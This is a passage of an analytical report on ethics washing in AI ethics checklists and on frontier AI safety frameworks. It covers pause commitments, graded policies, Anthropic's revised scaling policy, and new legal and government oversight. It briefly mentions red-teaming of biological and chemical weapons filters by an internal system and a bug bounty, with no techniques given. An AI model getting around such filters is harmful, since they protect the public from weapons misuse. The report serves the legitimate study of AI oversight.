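The disclosure figures also suggest that publicity is not the main use of these tools. Naming a voluntary framework in an annual report takes almost no effort, yet few of the large companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data did so, while far more disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Companies that want to look responsible may find that a general statement is enough.

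### Whether their conduct stays the same

Neither critics nor defenders have the evidence to settle this claim, because nobody has compared the products of similar companies with and without a checklist. Hagendorff expects little change because the penalties for ignoring ethics, such as a damaged reputation or exclusion from a professional body, are weak. The record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme makes his view more plausible, but it is not evidence about AI.

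Metcalf and colleagues suggest how a checklist could fail to change conduct even when everyone is honest. A team that finishes a repeatable procedure may get an "illusion of completion" and assume it has dealt with the ethics. For instance, an engineer who would have worried about a facial recognition product for weeks might stop worrying the day she submits the form.

The same study gives a reason to think that outsiders underestimate the benefits. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so the public hears about scandals and announcements but not cancellations. One interviewee had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into practical guidance for screening out problematic business customers. If her company refused to sell software to a repressive police force, the people protected by that decision would probably never find out.

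### Whether checklists delay or weaken law

Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the company received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and instead blamed the British government.

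Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission didn't simply call for technology to respect it. People may be able to go to court when their legal rights are violated, but not when a company ignores a voluntary guideline. Wagner feared that companies would start to treat rights as optional. He still thought that ethics, alongside the law, could improve the design of technology.

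Some people in the industry hoped that ethics would prevent regulation. Metcalf and colleagues report that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely described it as self-regulation needed to "stave off" more government regulation. Times Higher Education reports that Metzinger accused technology companies of funding academic ethics research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation. This evidence concerns what companies wanted. To show that the strategy worked, critics would need to find a rule that lawmakers delayed or weakened because of it.

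The closest EU parallel is a pause in the expert group's work. The group also had to advise the Commission on how to regulate AI, but it interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta thought the delay suited DIGITALEUROPE and its members. The group still published its policy recommendations on the Commission's schedule, in June 2019. The pause probably left less time to argue about legislation, but it can't explain why the AI Act took until 2024.

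The EU eventually passed a binding law, the AI Act, which covers several of the uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It does not cover military AI. Some of the proposed red lines that were removed from the voluntary document therefore became law at least partly, although with exceptions.

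One reply to the charge of ethics washing is that voluntary lists can lead to law. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of bioethics, where long debates about subjects such as cloning and stem cell research gradually influenced legislation. They use the comparison to argue for more regulation of AI, because software developers, unlike doctors, usually don't need a licence that they could lose for misconduct. Some industry objections during the EU pilot also fit this reply. Chivot opposed the explainability questions partly because future law might be based on them, which suggests that not everyone in industry expected the list to replace law.

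Even so, the AI Act's references to the Guidelines don't prove that they had much influence. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background in April 2020, Metzinger and another ethicist from the group complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper on AI. The Guidelines delayed the Act if the EU would have passed a similar law in 2022 without them, and helped if it would have waited until 2027, but nobody can observe what the EU would have done.

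The clearest delay came later, with the Digital Omnibus. Critics would have to show that voluntary assessments helped persuade lawmakers to pass it.

### Whether companies intend it

Intent is the hardest part of the charge to prove. The dispute over red lines suggests that industry members wanted a weaker text. They may have been trying to prevent future bans, or thought that prohibitions didn't belong in a general guide for companies. Internal emails might settle the question, but none seem to be public.

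People in the same company can also have different aims. Metcalf and colleagues say there is no reason to doubt that technology workers want to do good, ethical work. One of their interviewees, however, said ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, and another said boards and lawyers cared mainly about the risk to the company.

Self-interest of this kind is not ethics washing. Suppose a company's lawyer pays for a bias test only because she fears a lawsuit. If the test leads engineers to fix the hiring software, the women who apply for jobs benefit as much as if she had acted out of principle.

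A company can also look deceptive when it is only short of staff. Deng and colleagues found that a lack of time and money can turn fairness evaluations into a performance, which some people then criticise as ethics washing. Here the company may have sincerely adopted the policy but failed to fund it, which is decoupling. This excuse weakens if the responsible AI team tells managers every year that it can't do its job and the company keeps advertising the team's work, because the managers then know that the advertising is misleading.

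### Bietti's warning about ethics bashing

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees that ethics washing exists and is growing. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she warns against the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", her term for treating ethics as nothing more than the boards and self-governance schemes that companies set up in its name. Critics who do this come to see moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or an academic distraction from practical problems.

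Bietti treats ethics as inquiry into what people should do, including whether companies should regulate themselves. Critics of ethics washing rely on it too. Someone who wants to ban citizen scoring, for example, needs an ethical reason why it is wrong. Green (2021), who is much more critical of the industry, similarly says the real dispute is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it.

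Her argument does little to defend checklists, because a checklist is one of the tools she says people confuse with ethics. It supports a hospital team that uses the questions to discuss whether software should rank patients at all, but offers little support to a team that rates itself "fully adequate" and moves on.

### Useless without deceit, useful with publicity

An assessment can achieve very little without being used to deceive anyone. The Norwegian marketplace got little out of ALTAI, but it let researchers publish its low scores and didn't claim to have improved its recommender.

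A company can also benefit from a checklist and then boast about using it. For example, a vendor of hiring software might answer a checklist question about bias, discover that its product ranks women too low, and delay the release by two months to fix it. The vendor might then write in its brochure, "We assess our products for fairness." The claim would be self-serving, but it would also be true, and the product would be better.

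Publicity might even help the vendor's staff. When a manager wants to skip the next assessment to save time, an engineer can point out that the company has promised customers it will do one. The same brochure would be ethics washing if the vendor had assessed only a tool for booking meeting rooms and let customers believe it had assessed the hiring software.

### Signs that separate the cases

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical frameworks from superficial ones. A serious framework involves outsiders early and regularly, allows independent oversight, and makes the reasons for each decision clear. It also has a stable and justified list of standards, does not replace fundamental rights, and explains how its commitments relate to the law.

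ALTAI, which came out two years later, gets a mixed result. Its seven requirements have not changed since 2019, and the expert group recommends a separate assessment of fundamental rights. But ALTAI provides no independent oversight, and companies can keep their answers and decisions secret.

These criteria are better for judging a framework than for judging a company that uses it. One company might publish its ALTAI answers and invite an auditor to check them, while another might just file them away. The next table lists signs an outsider could look for in a company's conduct.

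| What to look for | Serious use | Possible washing |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Poor results and unsolved problems appear as well as good ones | The company says only that it did an assessment |
| Decision-maker | A named person can delay a release and must give reasons for approving it | A committee gives advice that product managers can ignore |
| Changed products | Dated records link an answer to a fault and then to a fix | The company makes general claims about "improving" its AI |
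| Stopped products | The company can describe a launch it cancelled or a customer it refused | It has no example after years of assessments |
| Choice of systems | The riskiest products come first | The company assesses only harmless ones |
| Position on law | It supports specific rules that would cost it money | It cites its checklist as a reason to have no rules |

The last row uses the word "specific" because a company can support "sensible regulation" in general while opposing every actual proposal. Hagendorff notes that even when Google called for laws on AI, its demands remained vague and superficial.

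A sign is useful only if companies that are ethics washing show it less often than sincere ones. Press releases fail this test, because both kinds of company can issue them. Suppose that 100 companies advertise a checklist and 30 of them are ethics washing. If 20 of the 70 sincere companies publish a poor result, but only one of the other 30 does, the sign is very informative when it appears:

- Washing among companies that publish a poor result: 1 / 21 ≈ 5%
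- Washing among companies that don't: 29 / 79 ≈ 37%

With these invented numbers, publishing a poor result cuts the chance that a company is ethics washing from 30% to 5%, while not publishing one raises it only to 37%. Silence is weak evidence of washing because many sincere companies will also keep quiet for fear of admitting a known risk.

A large customer can partly get around this problem by asking to see the records in confidence. Before buying hiring software, for example, an employer could ask who approved the last few releases, what the assessments found and what the engineers changed. If a vendor had assessed 40 products without changing, delaying or dropping any of them, the employer would have good reason to doubt that the assessments mattered.

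## Frontier safety frameworks: what companies promised, what they did and how the checklist record applies

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Frameworks go further than most ethics checklists because a good one specifies in advance which result would make the company stop. Researchers have graded the texts and found them vague. It is harder to establish whether companies keep their promises, but four leading developers have reportedly weakened the most important one, the promise to pause.

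### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same four steps. Take the danger that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

1. The company describes the risk, in this case that someone with an undergraduate science degree could make and use such a weapon with the model's help.
2. It sets a threshold, which is the level of ability at which the model would give that person significant help, and tests the model against it.
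3. It decides which safeguards a model past the threshold needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.
4. It decides whether to go ahead. A company with a pause commitment has promised to stop developing or releasing the model if the safeguards are not ready.

The research group METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it rewrote its policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since made the same promise.

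METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. At least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had therefore not published one a year and a half after the summit. Three of the best-known developers had started before Seoul, so the summit probably did more to spread the practice than to create it.

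All twelve documents describe safeguards against misuse, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### What the texts commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve documents. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The March 2026 version of the study scores each document on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

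Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

That last figure can be much higher than any real company's score because companies are good at different things. Suppose there are only two criteria. One company scores 80% and 0%, and another scores 0% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%.

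| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median | Best practice of all peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, turned into measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
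| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision and what the public can see | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where it should be the easiest to close, since a company can appoint a senior risk officer without new science. Only Anthropic documented such a role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Risk analysis looks harder, because even the best practices combined reach only 28%. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state its risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. For example, a company might say it will accept no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. Every company scored below 25% on this. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

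If a company stated how much risk it would tolerate, outsiders could check the rest of its framework. The company could set pairs of thresholds, so that if a model passes a certain test of laboratory knowledge, its filters must stop a certain share of attempts to misuse it. The company would then have to show why stopping that share keeps the risk below its tolerance. If it later accepted a weaker filter, outsiders could see that it had lowered its standard.

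Most companies' frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps, including a pause, and do not make clear who has the final say. This wording gives companies a lot of room, since one that has promised to "consider" a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Kleczewski and Strowel made almost the same complaint about "appropriate" and "suitable" in the EU's draft checklist in 2019.

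These scores depend on a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was the lead author of the benchmark they used, and someone with a different idea of good risk management might have ranked the companies differently. The score also reflects which commitments a document contains, not their quality.

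Most importantly, the study graded documents rather than conduct. It can't show whether a company with a detailed framework follows it, or whether one with a two-page framework has an excellent security team. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts are more useful to companies developing their own practices than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

### Whether companies kept their promises

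The best count of how many promises companies kept covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

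The worst result was for the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. With three indicators per company, that average amounts to about 8 of 48 possible points.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, but the company may still have kept it. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect their models from theft, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and may have few weights of their own to protect. The scores could also be too generous, because a point rests on the company's own account of what it did. The 53% therefore measures public evidence, and the share of promises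 companies kept could be higher or lower.

The scores also don't show what the pledges changed. A company that already tested its models for dangerous abilities in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of the White House commitments. Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, describing what they did for each one, so that readers can judge what the companies would have done anyway.

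There is some evidence that a framework changed a product. Anthropic says it developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet its own policy, and it put those safeguards into effect in May 2025. Researchers have seldom found this kind of link between an ethics checklist and a safeguard. But the evidence is the company's own account, and a developer worried about biological weapons might have built the filters without a policy. Other companies have built similar filters, which could mean that the example spread or that the need was obvious.

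The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge conduct as well as documents. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, so the twelve existing documents leave out some important developers.

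These grades call for some caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions, a problem that also affected the Norwegian ALTAI scores.

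The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. This finding depends less on the reviewers' judgment than others do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic is a clear example of the change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy also included a commitment to pause.

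Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The remaining part of the pause commitment depends on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
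| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

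Version 3.0 calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic could then continue without breaking any of the three promises, but it would have to explain its reasoning in a public Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, would have to approve if its case relied heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

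The company still has some commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as maintaining at least its existing protections against amateurs making chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 also added duties, including a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals on which the company grades its own progress.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

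Anthropic's other reasons come from experience. Thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

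Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became more dangerous, but they moved slowly. Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

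The collective action argument is serious. If five companies are about to build equally dangerous models, a pause by one removes at most a fifth of the danger, and possibly less if its customers switch to a competitor. But all five could make the same argument, and then none would pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

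Suppose, for example, that two careful companies each have a risk score of 1 and a careless one has a score of 4. Each careful company promises only to be no riskier than the average of its two rivals. That average is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so both can raise their risk to 2.5 without breaking the promise. The average each must meet is then (2.5 + 4) / 2 = 3.25, so both can raise their risk again, and this can continue until both are close to 4. Anthropic's promises are better than the ones in this example because they include some fixed protections and a duty to follow rivals that improve, but they don't prevent the same drift in the safeguards that matter for the most advanced models.

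Loosening a promise is also in tension with Anthropic's own theory of how it influences others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competitors feel strong pressure to match it, partly because they want to hire the same people. If examples are that powerful, a leading company that loosens its promise may make it easier for others to loosen theirs.

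People close to the company disagree about how firm the original promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A critic who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the post's concession.

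The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but would rather it do so openly than silently break them just before a release. That seems right as far as it goes, since anyone who reads the new policy at least knows what the company no longer promises. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but chose not to.

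The evidence on the other three companies is thinner than on Anthropic. In its earlier framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI's earlier framework required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since retreated from such commitments, and that some of the four companies cite competitors as the reason. However, its summary does not set the old and new wording side by side. All four also had voluntary bans on military uses of their models, which they gradually reversed between 2024 and 2026.

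### A delay that no promise required

Later versions of Anthropic's policy moved slightly back. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations outside the three in the table. A promise to consider pausing is weak, for the reason Stelling and colleagues give. Version 3.4 also requires the trust to approve outside reviewers, whereas version 3.0 asked only for consultation.

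Four months later, though, Anthropic did delay a model, moving the start of training for its next one by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

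Amodei presents these steps as voluntary, so Anthropic, which had weakened its pause commitment, took an action that the commitment's text apparently did not require. A study of the documents alone would have missed this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay may also have cost the company less than it appears to. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the six-week delay will make the model safer. One delay also does not show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, the situation a firm commitment would have covered.

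The Index notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

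### What the law now requires

Parts of the frameworks are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and handles models it uses only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

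The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society as a whole. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The code is stricter than most of the voluntary texts in requiring measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers on the same scale as for high-risk systems. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the 3% limit comes to €1.2 billion, far more than a single fine in California.

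California's approach may lead companies to make vaguer promises. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might break. A promise to pause when a model passes a specific test is riskier to publish than a promise to "take appropriate steps". New York's hiring law created a similar problem by making it safer for employers to keep a bad audit to themselves. The EU's demand for measurable tiers should partly counteract the incentive to be vague.

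Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary documents separate. Anthropic says it meets legal requirements through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not necessarily break the law.

State rules may not last either. A White House proposal would override state AI laws with a national standard, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal had not become law by July 2026.

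### When the government can stop a release

Events in the United States have made it harder to tell what "voluntary" means. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order said it created no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The model returned on 1 July. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

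In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". But the White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

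Companies can ignore ALTAI without consequences. American developers can also legally decline a voluntary review, but they know that the government has already stopped one release, which gives them a much stronger reason to cooperate.

The suspension of Fable 5 had roughly the effect a pause commitment should have, keeping a powerful model off the market while someone considered the danger, but it happened outside the company's framework. A framework can specify in advance which test result will stop a model and which safeguards will allow it to return. When an order is based on general national security concerns, the company has little idea how to prepare, and the public has little idea whether the model was safer when it came back.

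### Comparing frameworks with checklists

The five steps from adopting a checklist to reducing harm also apply to frontier frameworks, but the weak points are in different places.

| Step | Ethics checklists | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Nobody knows how many companies use them | Twelve known companies by December 2025, and the law now requires some to have one |
| Accurate answers | Busy staff often lack documents or test results | Specialists test the model directly, but may not know whether it has passed a threshold |
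| Someone with power | Often unclear who can delay a release | Sometimes named executives, who also have commercial goals |
| Changed product | Very few documented cases | Some cases, mostly reported by the companies |
| Less harm | Measurable in principle, but rarely measured | Very hard to measure, because the harms are rare and extreme |

Much of the research on checklist uptake and usability matters less for frontier safety frameworks. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so researchers can read every framework and avoid selection effects. These companies also employ people to test for dangerous abilities full time. A clearer form or a better glossary would not solve the frameworks' main problems.

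The frameworks' terms are almost as vague as the checklists' were, and companies still grade themselves. In Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. But the chief executive also has to keep the company ahead of its competitors. The Index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the internal safety group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives.

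Companies also set the thresholds they judge themselves by. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold isn't necessarily a weaker one, but outsiders should still want to know the reason for each change, as they would if a team deleted a question from its checklist.

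Some of the evidence is private for both checklists and frameworks, but less so for frameworks, because anyone can read a company's framework and quote it back to the company later, as Anthropic's critics did. Outsiders can also look for signs that a company is using an assessment seriously rather than for ethics washing, such as a cancelled launch or support for a specific law. Amodei's essay does fairly well on the second sign because it proposes binding audits and speed limits that would also restrict his own company.

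Outside testers may be the biggest difference. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. That is far more access than the three analysts of the Norwegian recommender had. What the testers may examine matters as much as their independence. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review that "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's certifiers had a similarly narrow task, and certification had no measurable effect on accidents.

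A separate outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports does cover the substance, including whether the reviewer agrees with the company about the level of risk. Version 3.0 required this review only when a report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out important information. When that version came out, the company said its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running trials. Version 3.4 lets the trust request a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company chooses them.

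The final step is much harder to measure for frameworks than for checklists. There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial, and catastrophes are too rare for researchers to use them to compare good frameworks with bad ones. If each of twelve companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the expected number would be 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years.

Companies can measure whether their safeguards work. One of Anthropic's public goals was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company graded itself, but it had set the comparison and deadline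 in advance, so an outside tester with the right access could repeat the test. A checklist question such as "Did you put appropriate safeguards in place?" doesn't specify a test that anyone could repeat.

The most useful lesson from the checklists is therefore to ask for a result that someone else can check, and to decide beforehand what happens if it is bad. A framework could require independent testers to spend four weeks trying to get weapons advice from each new model, require the company to publish how often they succeed, and let a named person outside the management block the release if they succeed too often. Competitors could adopt the same test, which would also help a careful company see whether it would be the only one to pause.
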